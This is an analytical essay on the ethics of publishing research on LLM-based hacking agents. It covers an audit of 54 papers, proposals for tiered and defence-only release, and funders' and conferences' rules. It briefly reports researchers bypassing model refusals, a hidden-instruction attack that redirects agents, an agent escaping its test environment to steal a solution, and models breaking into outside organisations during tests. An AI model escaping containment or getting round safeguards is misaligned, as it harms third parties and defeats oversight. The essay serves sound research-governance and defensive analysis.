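Happe and Cito included papers whose main contribution was an agent that uses a language model to choose and carry out attack steps, provided the researchers had run the agent and reported results. Agents that wait for a person to approve each command qualified. On 8 June 2026, a search of Scopus, an index of published research, returned 215 candidates, of which 35 met the criteria. Scopus omits many papers that researchers have only posted online, so Happe and Cito also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early, influential works on hacking agents, and added 19 more.

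The auditors wrote or co-wrote five of the 54 papers, including one of those two early works. They were therefore partly assessing their own work, but they don't seem to have been lenient. For example, they note that both early works got around a language model's refusals, and that none of the 54 papers mentions reporting such a bypass to the model's provider.

The audit excluded benchmarks, tests of models' abilities, programs that only generate exploits, chatbots that only give advice, and companies' threat reports. This leaves out some careful work, such as MobileCybench, whose developers decided item by item what to release. It may also leave out careless work, so it is hard to say which way the exclusions shift the results. The audit covers only a small part of the field. *A Survey on Agentic Security* classified 274 papers, although many of those concern attacks on AI agents or defences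 for them.

Each paper received a score on eleven points. Happe and Cito took ten of them from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The eleventh, the effect of future models, is their own. Happe scored all the papers and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored the papers using the same written instructions, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement. They don't report the number of disagreements, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on judgement.

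### What the papers reported

Seven of the eleven points applied to every paper:

| What Happe and Cito looked for | Needed for full credit | Papers with full credit | Partial credit | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discussion of ethics | A separate section | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Who benefits from the work | At least two groups | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Harms as well as benefits | An explicit weighing and a decision | 4 | 20 | 30 |
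| Dual use | A concrete example or effect | 19 | 12 | 23 |
| The effect of better models | Possible harm, not just better performance | 2 | 7 | 45 |
| Protection of the experiment | Two separate safeguards | 18 | 31 | 5 |
| Advice for defenders | Advice specific to AI attackers | 4 | 13 | 37 |

In all 54 papers, the researchers named somebody who would benefit. In 39, they wrote that human testers are scarce or that agents would make security testing available to more people. They counted attackers among the people the work would affect in only 17. Leaving attackers out is strange, because untrained people who can test a network with an agent can also use it to attack one.

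Only nine of the 54 papers mentioned how their agents would change as language models improved. They mostly described the change as a performance benefit, though two added that misuse would also become easier. Better models can have a large effect on an agent, as Happe and Cito found with their Cochise harness.

The four remaining points depended on what the researchers had done. Nine papers reported no review by an ethics board, although Happe and Cito thought one might have been appropriate. In four of these, the agent reached a practice machine over the public internet, where a mistake could have affected somebody else's computer. Only one paper reported new software flaws, and its authors had told the vendors about them.

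In another nine papers, researchers described getting around a model's safeguards, and in three more they chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. Happe and Cito conclude that defenders should not count on an attacker's model to refuse harmful requests. They also want researchers to report bypasses to the model's provider and allow time for a fix before publishing. This kind of coordinated disclosure suits hosted models fairly well, because the company hosting a model can change its safeguards, but it would do less for open-weight models.

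Researchers released their code for 21 of the papers (39%). For another six (11%), they did not release the code but printed the prompts that guide the attack, so half the papers supplied material that an attacker could use directly. In four papers (7%), the researchers said they were withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons. In the other 23, they did not mention whether the code was available.

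Some of those 23 groups may have held their code back as a precaution, consulted an ethics board or privately warned an AI company without writing about it. Happe and Cito acknowledge this and describe a missing item as a gap in reporting, not an accusation. They would have had to contact the researchers to find out what each group had done.

### Protecting the laboratory and protecting the public

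In 49 of the 54 papers (91%), the researchers described how they kept their experiment under control. Typically they ran the agent on isolated or virtual machines, had a person approve its commands, or told it in the prompt which targets it could attack. These measures keep an agent from damaging the researchers' own systems or accessing someone else's during a test.

These safeguards don't protect anyone from a person who downloads the agent later. That person chooses the network and the target, and can rewrite the prompt or switch off the approval step, as the operator did in the Thai finance ministry intrusion. To protect the public, researchers have to restrict who gets the agent or make its attacks easier to stop.

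Seventeen papers (31%) advised defenders on how to stop the attacks. Most of the advice was short and general, such as recommending that organisations tighten their systems' settings. Four papers gave advice specific to AI attackers, including traps that waste an agent's time and detection rules that look for patterns typical of language models. General advice can still help because, as Happe and Cito point out, nearly all the agents relied on well-known attacks, which ordinary precautions help to prevent.

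Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged dual use in 19 of 27 papers, compared with 12 of 27 where neither was available. They may have had more reason to discuss misuse because they were about to publish an attack tool. They also reported countermeasures more often (in 41% of papers against 26%), but the extra countermeasures were all general advice. The two groups had the same number of papers with a concrete countermeasure.

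### How large the gap is

Happe and Cito's main finding is a "recognition-without-mitigation gap" of roughly four to one. Researchers acknowledged dual use in 31 papers and reported a concrete countermeasure in eight. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the researchers had reported a flaw or a bypass, restricted access for security reasons, or given advice specific to AI attackers. Counting flaw reports is generous, because reporting a flaw doesn't limit what the agent can do to other software.

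The ratio of papers that recognize dual use to papers with a concrete countermeasure depends heavily on how one counts. Here, any mention of dual use counts as recognition, but a countermeasure counts only if it received full credit. If both recognition and countermeasures need full credit, the figures are 19 papers and eight, or about 2.4 to 1. If partial credit is enough for both, the ratio is below two to one. Happe and Cito also made a very charitable estimate, which treated silence about code as deliberate caution and laboratory safeguards as a sign that researchers had misuse in mind. Even then, 52 papers showed awareness and 38 showed some countermeasure.

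Better evidence comes from the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use. In 15 of these, the researchers reported no countermeasure, not even general advice, and in 24 they reported no concrete countermeasure. Researchers who acknowledged dual use more often offered at least general advice than those who didn't (52% against 9%). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance.

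### The Menlo Report and the conference rules

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 Menlo Report sets out four ethical principles for research on computers and networks. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, usually by asking for informed consent, and protecting those who can't decide. Beneficence means weighing likely benefits against likely harms and reducing the harms. Justice means distributing the benefits and burdens of research fairly. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law, being open about methods and taking responsibility for the results.

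An attack agent that runs only on its developers' own machines raises few consent problems. The other three principles are harder to satisfy because a released agent might harm people who had no part in the research and may gain nothing from it.

Most of the leading security conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, but their own rules for 2026 differed considerably. USENIX Security had the most demanding rules, requiring authors to identify everyone their research might affect, describe the harms they had reduced and those that remained, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. It also warned that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do or publish the research.

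IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* required an ethics section in every paper, but authors who saw no ethical issues could write "None". ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* required a section only if a paper raised ethical concerns, such as by using people's data, and referred authors to USENIX Security's policy for details. NDSS made the section optional but expected authors to address the harms of doing and publishing their research. IEEE Euro S&P's *Call for Papers* had a similar general rule. According to Happe and Cito, ACM AsiaCCS had only a sentence or two on ethics.

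| Conference in 2026 | Separate ethics section | Steps to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required, with a list of remaining harms |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Required for personal or sensitive data |
| ACM CCS | Required if the paper raises concerns | Required if the paper raises concerns |
| NDSS | Optional | General duty to address harms |
| IEEE Euro S&P | Not required | General duty to address harms |
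| ACM AsiaCCS | Not required | No specific rule |

All six conferences could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Happe and Cito calculate that most of the 54 papers would have broken the 2026 rules, since only 20 had a separate ethics section and only four explicitly weighed harms against benefits. Most of the papers came out before these rules, so the figures are a baseline for later comparison rather than a count of violations.

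The rules also apply to little of this research. According to Happe and Cito's list, only two of the 35 papers from Scopus appeared at the six conferences, one at USENIX Security and one at AsiaCCS. The rest appeared in journals or at other conferences, many of them small. Stricter rules at the six conferences might improve the most prominent papers but would not affect most of the others, or papers that researchers only post online.

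Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap even where they apply, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. Researchers who test an agent in an isolated laboratory usually don't need an ethics review, and those who use known attacks have no new flaws to disclose. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethics discussions in security papers often fall short because authors are unaware of the ethical implications. If so, requiring authors to write an analysis could help. But awareness isn't always enough, since 15 papers acknowledged dual use and reported no countermeasure.

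For 2027, USENIX Security strongly encourages an ethics appendix instead of requiring one, and expects authors to make a substantial effort only when the risk is new or serious. It had been the only one of the six to require every paper to report its mitigations. IEEE S&P has moved closer to what Happe and Cito want. Under its 2027 call, *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, researchers who develop new tools, including new kinds of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how others could use them for harm. The 2026 call had no such rule.

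The same conferences also press authors to publish their code and data so that others can check the results. In 2026 USENIX Security let authors hold back attack methods until defences were in place. That exception suits software flaws better than attack agents, because nobody can patch an agent's general ability to attack. Anything authors gave the reviewers had to stay public once the conference accepted the paper. For 2027 authors can show reviewers material they don't intend to publish, which suits attack agents much better because reviewers can check the results without the agent becoming public.

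### The checklist applied to a paper on endpoint logs

Happe and Cito turned the conference rules into a checklist for papers on attack agents and added some items of their own. In short, researchers should:

1. Put the discussion of ethics in a separate section.
2. Name the different groups the work affects, and how it affects them.
3. Weigh the harms against the benefits, and explain why they continued the research and published it.
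4. Reduce each harm, both in the laboratory and in outside use, or admit that it remains.
5. Describe concrete ways in which someone could misuse the agent.
6. Explain how better models could change the analysis.
7. Involve an ethics board if people take part in the evaluation, if the agent targets someone else's system, or if it reaches its target over the public internet.
8. Report new flaws to vendors, and bypassed safeguards to the model's provider.
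9. Tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent.

Suppose a university group obtains endpoint logs from an EDR vendor, covering intrusions at 200 of the vendor's customers. The group trains an open-weight model on the logs to choose an intruder's next step, and tests it in an isolated network. The group plans to publish the trained model and the code but not the logs.

The group's ethics section would have to cover the vendor, the 200 customers and their employees, the security teams who might practise against the model, and the organisations that someone might attack with it. The group would have to argue that more realistic practice for defenders is worth the risk of giving intruders a model that has learned from 200 break-ins. An isolated network covers only the laboratory half of item 4. For outside use, the group could keep the model on its own servers. If it publishes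 the model anyway, it should admit that it cannot withdraw the model and that users could remove any safeguards.

For item 5, the group might describe an inexperienced intruder who has got into a company's network and uses the model to decide where to go next. Item 6 is harder. The group's trained model doesn't improve the way a harness does when someone connects it to a better model. But someone with the logs could train a stronger model on them, so the group would have to consider how safe the logs are. The uplift might also shrink over time if general-purpose models learn the same things from other sources.

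For item 9, the group could record its model's attacks with an endpoint sensor and tell defenders which records revealed the attacks. This would be far more useful than general advice to install patches.

The checklist has no item about where training data comes from. Read literally, item 7 would not require this project to go to an ethics board, because nobody takes part in the evaluation and the test network belongs to the group. Yet the logs record what thousands of employees did on their computers at work. The general conference rules are stricter here than the specialised checklist. In 2026 IEEE S&P asked authors who analyse data derived from people, even if anonymised, to state whether an ethics board had approved the work, where applicable. Authors with sensitive data also had to explain how they had reduced the harm to anyone it identified.

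A group could therefore complete the checklist without stating whether the customers had agreed to this use of their logs, or whether it had removed passwords and user names before training. It could also skip testing whether the model repeats parts of the logs when prompted. The logs might show weaknesses that some customers have not yet fixed, but item 8 covers telling software vendors, not warning the owners of badly configured networks. A careful group would deal with all this under items 2 and 4, because the customers and their employees are among the people affected, but the less careful groups that most need a checklist might not think of it.

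Release conditions have no item of their own either, although Happe and Cito scored them in the audit and want conferences to ask about them. The audit recorded only the release of code and prompts. If the imaginary group published its trained model, its telemetry or the attack traces from its tests but kept its code and prompts, the audit could count its paper among those that released nothing. When an agent's skill comes from training, the model and the data are likely to matter more to an attacker than the code.

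The checklist also doesn't require researchers to measure uplift. The imaginary group could estimate what the logs contributed by testing the same open-weight model with and without the extra training, a comparison that CrowdStrike has not published for Red Tempest. If the logs added little, publishing the model would be less risky, but the group would also have had less reason to use the customers' data. Without the comparison, the group could only guess at the harms and benefits it must weigh under item 3.

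## Researchers' proposals for releasing attack agents

Happe and Cito's audit examined what researchers had already done about misuse, and two other papers from 2026 propose what they should do. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want defenders to build strong attack agents before criminals do, and to run them only under controlled conditions. Happe and colleagues, in their ethics paper, argue that attack agents are unpredictable in three ways at once, so safeguards designed for older tools no longer work. Both groups would withhold the strongest attack models from the public. However, Zhuo and colleagues treat attack ability as the foundation of defence, while Happe and colleagues would prioritise research that helps defenders more than attackers.

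### The case for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues start from the cost of an attack. Breaking into an unfamiliar system used to take an expert a lot of time, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. Small organisations with unusual software were often not worth the trouble. With an agent, a criminal can tailor the attack to each target and still make money even if most attempts fail. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 200 succeeds, 10,000 attempts cost $10,000 and produce 50 victims, so the criminal profits if the average victim yields more than $200.

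Zhuo and colleagues also think developers cannot prevent such attacks by restricting models. Removing attack code from the training data leaves the general reasoning and programming skills that an attack needs. Attackers can trick a model trained to refuse harmful requests, or cheaply retrain it if they have a copy. Filters on individual requests can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, and an attacker who hosts the model can leave the filters out. Access controls stop working once somebody leaks a model or builds an equivalent.

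Zhuo and colleagues concluded that defenders must attack their own systems on the same scale as attackers do. Conventional tools find flaws but are poor at predicting which ones an attacker would use, and how. When the paper came out in February, most attack agents were general models following workflows that experts had written. Zhuo and colleagues called agents trained for the task "underexplored" and proposed training them in practice networks, which record each attack from first exploration to break-in and can reward success automatically. CrowdStrike announced Red Tempest seven months later.

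Events have supported Zhuo and colleagues' economic premise better than their conclusion. The groups in Anthropic's September report used agents to attack more victims, and faster. But they used general-purpose models, which defenders can also use to test their own systems. Releasing a specially trained attack model is easier to justify if criminals will soon have one too. Zhuo and colleagues call AI-driven attacks inevitable, but that does not mean criminals will soon have such a model.

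### Three safeguards for attack agents

Zhuo and colleagues accept that teaching agents to hack is defensible only if the ability serves defence. They propose three safeguards:

1. **Capability-tiered release.** Developers test each version of an agent on standard attack tasks and assign it to a tier, which determines where and how it may run.
2. **Audited environments.** Attack agents run only in replicas of real systems, cut off from the public internet and with no more tools than they need. A tamper-evident log, which shows if anyone has altered it, records every tool call and failure.
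3. **Defence-only agents.** The attack agent finds a flaw and proves that it is exploitable. Developers turn the trace into patches and tests, and use it to train a separate agent that detects attacks, diagnoses flaws and repairs them. They release the defensive agent but not the attacker.

CrowdStrike's SafeMind already pairs an attacker with a defender in a replica network, and CrowdStrike plans to go further than this proposal by offering the attacker to vetted customers.

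Tiers depend on good measurement, but Zhuo and colleagues say existing tests leave out important parts of an attack, such as combining several exploits. They also don't propose a number of tiers or a threshold for any of them. A harness could also end up in the wrong tier even if nobody changes its code, because harnesses such as Cochise work much better with newer models.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

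Happe and colleagues point out that security testers have handled unpredictable tools before. In each of their examples, one thing was hard to predict, and limits on other things compensated for it.

| Hard to predict | Older example | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool will find | Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails | They only report failures, and running them takes equipment that mainly defenders have |
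| What effects it will have | The scanner Nessus, which can upset fragile machinery in a power plant | Few people can get into the plant, and testers agree on limits in advance |
| Who will use it | Metasploit, which gave many people ready-made exploits | It has a fixed set of exploits, and the operator picks the target |

AI agents combine all three problems. Their actions vary from run to run, and a model may invent a reason for an action after taking it. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who gives an agent the best safeguards available, and a user who later connects it to a stronger model that gets around those safeguards. They think it would be hard to blame the developer for something nobody could have foreseen. A safety review before release can therefore cover only the models that exist at the time.

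The effects are open-ended too. Hidden instructions on a website can redirect a visiting agent to attack somebody else. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to solve a hacking challenge escaped its test environment and stole the solution instead. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests.

Human testers used to spend years in training, where they also learned the profession's ethics. A beginner with an agent can skip both the training and the ethics, and may not be able to tell whether the agent is doing what it should.

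The claim that older safeguards fail together is somewhat too strong. An isolated network limits the damage regardless of what the agent does or who wrote its instructions, as long as the isolation holds, so the audited environment is the most promising of the three safeguards. Zhuo and colleagues call it the "primary protection boundary", but they wrote five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A university group with a small budget should not assume that it can contain an agent if OpenAI couldn't contain its own.

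### Recommendations for each group

Happe and colleagues address their advice to the people who can act on it, since criminals will ignore voluntary codes.

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers and tool builders | Make defence the explicit aim and restrict access to attack components. Keep a person in control outside isolated tests. Log the agent's actions, test it with at least two models, and publish what the harness can and cannot refuse |
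| Model developers | Keep models with attack abilities on their own servers and check customers' identities. Add safeguards even though some people will bypass them |
| Publishers and conferences | Require authors to assess dual use and describe how others could modify the tool |
| Defenders and software maintainers | Prepare for more reports of flaws, remove unused code, and have people check fixes |
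| Governments | Require human oversight in regulated industries, fund open-source maintainers, and create new training routes for junior staff. Agree on international rules that exempt legitimate research |

Testing an agent with two models helps show how much of its skill comes from the harness and how much from the model. The research exemption reflects the trouble that earlier export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement caused for ordinary security work.

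The advice to maintainers draws on the experience of cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices. In early 2026, its maintainers stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws after a flood of bad AI-generated reports. The share of valid reports had fallen from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025. AI-assisted reports have since become much better, but the maintainers now spend hours a day on the good ones. This is also a problem for Zhuo and colleagues' plan, because an attack agent that finds thousands of flaws helps defenders only if somebody has time to fix them.

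The advice to model developers is harder to apply. Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models because defenders can inspect them and run them privately, but they make an exception for models with attack abilities. General-purpose models now have such abilities without special training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not trained specifically for security, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Read literally, the exception could cover most leading models.

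### Dual-use research of concern

Biologists have a review system for research that could help someone cause a disaster. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined such research as life-science work whose results someone could misuse, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat. The policy had one list of dangerous germs and toxins and another of worrying outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. If a project matched both lists, the researcher reported it, a committee at their institution assessed the risk, and the funding agency also reviewed it.

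The system grew partly out of disputes over bird flu. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) recount in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* how scientists altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The scientists said the work would help protect public health, but critics doubted that the benefit justified the danger. Restrictions on publishing the results lasted only a few months.

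In July 2026 the US replaced its 2024 rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hinder work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

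Happe and colleagues suggest a similar system for attack agents. Before developers published a model, review boards would judge how easily its abilities could spread. For instance, a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself would stay unpublished, and researchers would test it only in isolation.

The researchers think the comparison with biology only partly holds, mainly because of cost. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits the number of people who could misuse a finding, whereas an AI model is cheap to run and costs almost nothing to copy. They also worry that, because attackers already have an advantage in resources, a paper that merely makes a known attack cheaper could do harm without being scientifically new. Reviewers looking for alarming discoveries might approve such a paper.

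Another difficulty is deciding what to review. Biology's 2024 rules started from a list of germs and toxins, but no such list exists for attack agents. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted an earlier set of seven biological categories to language models. Their version replaces germs that resist treatment or evade detection with models that make digital systems behave unpredictably or undetectably. They concluded that research on powerful generative AI as a whole belongs under the review system. No board could examine all of that research closely, so a workable list for attack agents would have to name particular abilities, as Happe and colleagues do in their sabotage example.

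### Whether tiers hold once someone copies a model

Tiered access can at most delay misuse, because it can't bring back a model that someone has stolen or published. When Zhuo and colleagues criticise other people's access controls, they note that even restricted models can leak and that others can build equivalents. Yet their own plan also relies on access control. They suggest restricting attack abilities to authorised people, which they admit is a significant challenge.

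In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks who loses time when a developer withholds a model. Commey assumes that each group gets an equivalent model by other means, such as theft or a rival's release, at a yearly rate λ, so the probability of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, an attacker has a 61% chance of having an equivalent after one year and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. Unskilled attackers with no other source would have gained the most.

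On these assumptions, tiers would mainly hold back unskilled attackers, while also hindering defenders to some extent. That trade-off may still be worthwhile, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. Nobody has measured the true rates. The nearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tier based on general hacking ability might therefore delay attackers' access by only a few months.

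Developers could use those months to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between attackers and defenders as a race. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it. If both sides get the same new model at the same time, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Defenders do better if they get it first. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

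The race model's estimates of AI ability come from a panel of language models, so it is better evidence for the order of release than for the size of the benefit. It still reveals a gap in Zhuo and colleagues' plan, which bases its tiers on how capable an agent is. The value of a delay depends on which defenders get the agent early and how quickly they can act.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an emergency. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's responders tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the responders finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

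Withholding a model should work better if it learned something from private telemetry that public sources lack, because rivals would need much longer to build an equivalent. The tier would then matter less than the security of the company holding the model.

### Whether a defence-only agent can be kept from attacking

Zhuo and colleagues say developers could safely release defence-only agents because these would not inherit the attacker's "dangerous action space", meaning the attack steps it can take. They report no experiment in which they trained such an agent and then tried to turn it into an attacker.

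Their own arguments give reasons for doubt. They write that attacks draw on general reasoning and programming skills, which a good defensive agent would also need. To diagnose a flaw, the agent has to work out how someone could exploit it. They also say that retraining undoes a model's safeguards cheaply. Someone who downloaded a defence-only agent could retrain it or connect it to attack tools. Happe and colleagues also accept that the line between defensive and offensive research isn't always clear, because a strong defence requires an understanding of attackers.

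A developer could limit this danger by keeping the defensive agent on its own servers, with only the tools it needs for detection and repair. But organisations that can't send their logs to an outside company then couldn't use it, and they are among those who would gain most from a free defensive agent.

Developers could also release only the agent's output, though this isn't entirely safe either. Landolt and colleagues note that attackers can now turn a patch into a working exploit within hours, a task that once took days or weeks. Tests that check a repair can be riskier than patches, because they often include the exact input that triggers the flaw. Detection rules are probably the safest output because they don't supply an exploit, though an attacker may learn from them what to avoid.

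### Who would review the agents

Zhuo and colleagues expect organisations to maintain audited environments, but they don't say who would audit them or assign the tiers. If the developer does both, it judges its own product and has a commercial reason to choose a lower tier.

Happe and colleagues want review boards specifically charged with considering how dangerous abilities might spread, and they want conferences to require dual-use assessments. University ethics boards seldom review experiments in isolated networks, so the new boards would fill a gap, but the new boards would need members who understand hacking. Happe and colleagues also mention an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee access to advanced models, but they think the current rivalry between countries makes one unlikely.

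Biology's new rules offer some practical ideas for reviewing attack agents. Each institution's committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous, and the independent body may check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Such checks would be useful for attack agents, because researchers who overlook a risk won't report it. The 90-day target for a review would be less suitable, since a stronger model might come out in the meantime.

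The biology system could not simply be extended to attack agents. It covers life sciences research at institutions that receive federal money, and other institutions are only encouraged to adopt similar procedures. Even within biology, the ban does not apply to purely computational research unless it involves a country, organisation or person that the government lists as a concern. A private company like CrowdStrike could develop an attack model with its own money without review by a board modelled on this system.

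### The safeguards applied to telemetry

Suppose a security company trains an attack model on telemetry from its customers' endpoints. The tests used for tiered release would measure how well the model attacks, but not what data it has memorized. A mediocre attack model might be placed in a low tier and released to many users, even though it could reproduce a customer's password. The telemetry itself would have no tier, because hacking tests can't be run on data. Yet someone who obtained it could use it to train a stronger model.

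Zhuo and colleagues propose an audited environment for running agents but don't extend it to training data. Such an environment would help protect the telemetry if the company also stored it and trained the model there. The environment would also create new sensitive records, like those left by SafeMind's runs on customers' replicas.

Defence-only release protects the data better, as long as the company keeps the model trained on telemetry private and publishes only detection rules. Customer details could still slip into the rules, but automatic checks like those in NVIDIA's test of SafeMind would catch the names of particular machines and users. These checks would not help if the company released a defensive model trained on raw command lines.

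Under data governance, Zhuo and colleagues discuss the measures that address telemetry most directly. These include finding and removing personal information, and using training methods that protect privacy. They consider data governance inadequate because controlling the data doesn't remove a model's ability to hack. That is a fair objection to data controls as a defence against attackers, but the controls can still help a customer whose passwords are in the logs.

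Removing passwords would not resolve the question of consent, which none of the three safeguards addresses. Happe and colleagues ask model developers to be open about their training data, which would at least let customers find out how a vendor had used their records. Zhuo and colleagues' plan to train agents in practice networks could avoid the issue, because staged attacks don't require customer telemetry. CrowdStrike would object that artificial attacks are too unrealistic to be very useful. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on staged attacks and the other on customers' records, would test that objection.

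## Conditions set by research funders

Funders can set conditions before a project starts, while researchers can still change their plans, whereas conferences mostly apply their ethics rules after the work is finished. Funders differ on whether to pay for research on attacks at all and how widely researchers should share what they produce.

### OpenAI's exclusion of offensive projects

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with $1 million, offered in multiples of $10,000 as cash, credits for using its models, or similar support. In the programme's rules, still online in mid-2026, OpenAI states that it will not consider "offensive-security projects" at this time, but it does not define the term.

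The first project idea on OpenAI's list is to collect and label data from defenders to train defensive agents. OpenAI also wants grantees to license or distribute their work for "maximal public benefit and sharing", and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for doing so. The rules therefore encourage researchers to assemble labelled records of attacks and publish them. A researcher could argue that keeping dangerous material private benefits the public more, but OpenAI does not mention this.

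OpenAI's current form, the *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, keeps both the exclusion and the sharing rule. OpenAI asks applicants whether they will create new datasets and how they will make their results available, but not how somebody might misuse the results or how the applicants will protect sensitive logs. Anyone who sends OpenAI a dataset must leave out confidential and personal information, but that instruction covers only what OpenAI receives, not what a grantee collects or publishes.

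OpenAI's own choices show how hard the exclusion is to apply. Its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes some of the projects it chose from more than 600 applications. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was designing agents that respond to intruders, which is plainly defensive. But a group at MIT was automating red-team work with a language model that plans a step, carries it out and reports the result. It was also testing agents on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agents look for flaws in a controlled environment. These are offensive agents in the ordinary sense. OpenAI may have meant to exclude only attacks without permission, or tools built for real intrusions, but applicants have to guess whether it did.

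The programme changed direction in 2026. OpenAI announced on 5 February that it would concentrate on large-scale use of its own models for defence, according to Grantable's third-party listing, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits and, in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, invited teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* lists the first recipients as the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Calif and Trail of Bits pair the models with experts in finding vulnerabilities, a skill that attackers also need.

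A team's track record is some evidence of how it will use a finding. Credits also give OpenAI more control than cash does, because grantees can spend them only on OpenAI's models and the company can presumably cut off anyone who breaks its usage rules.

### The AI Safety Fund's call for attack research

The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, paid researchers to measure how well AI can attack. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund with several philanthropies in October 2023, with more than $10 million. Grantable's summary of a 2024 tax filing lists a $1 million grant to the fund from OpenAI's non-profit arm. OpenAI thus helped to pay for offensive evaluations while its own programme excluded offensive projects. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI distinguishes measuring an attack from building a tool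 for one, but its grant rules do not make that distinction.

The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals, *RFP* (November 2024), covered tests of whether leading models can find and exploit new flaws, automate long attack sequences and adapt existing exploits. It also invited uplift studies, which compare people working with AI against people working without it. The fund wanted these studies to have robust comparison groups, such as people with other tools, internet access or an expert coach. Grants would range from $350,000 to $600,000 and last no more than a year.

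Applicants had to explain how they would handle and secure sensitive data and results throughout the project, and who would have access to them. They also needed a procedure for handling security-sensitive findings, particularly unexpected ones. That requirement suits research on agents, because an agent may find a flaw nobody was looking for. The fund preferred open-source licences but accepted limits on access if applicants could show that open release risked harm or compromised privacy.

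These were criteria for choosing proposals. The call does not specify what would happen if a grantee later released more than planned, although the separate grant agreement may.

The results of the call are harder to trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 projects that received more than $5 million between them. They came from several calls, including one on biosecurity, and the fund chose them from over 100 proposals. Three have titles that clearly concern hacking:

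- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform security operations with and without AI tools.
- Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark and running a human uplift study on "ICS", presumably industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power plants.
- The University of Illinois is evaluating the risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

At least two of the three projects compare people with and without AI, the kind of evidence missing from the debate over attack predictors. The announcement gives no release terms for any project, and it is not clear what the three have published. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund after its original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects.

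*CVE-Bench* (2025), a University of Illinois benchmark, tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in real web applications. It could be mistaken for a product of this call, but its acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* describes an $800,000 grant for work of this kind and mentions no condition on release. The benchmark's developers say they used only public flaws and exploits, but they encourage other researchers to add new attack methods, so each addition will need to be checked to confirm that its material was also already public.

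### The National Science Foundation's data plan

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has newer and more detailed data rules. It expects to spend about $60 million a year on *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, a programme with target dates from September 2025. The programme funds research projects at universities and non-profit organisations, with up to $1.2 million per project for up to four years.

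NSF rules out proposals that focus "primarily" on designing, developing or using offensive techniques, especially where the work could damage existing systems or raise legal, ethical or diplomatic concerns. The word "primarily" leaves room for a defensive project that stages attacks to test its methods. NSF's topics of interest include attackers' use of AI and the responsible use of AI to predict, detect and respond to attacks.

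Every proposal needs a data management and sharing plan of up to two pages, which reviewers assess. Where the points are relevant, the plan should cover:

- the harm that could come from collecting the data or accidentally releasing it, and how the researchers will protect the people and organisations it describes;
- whether they will seek approval from an ethics board;
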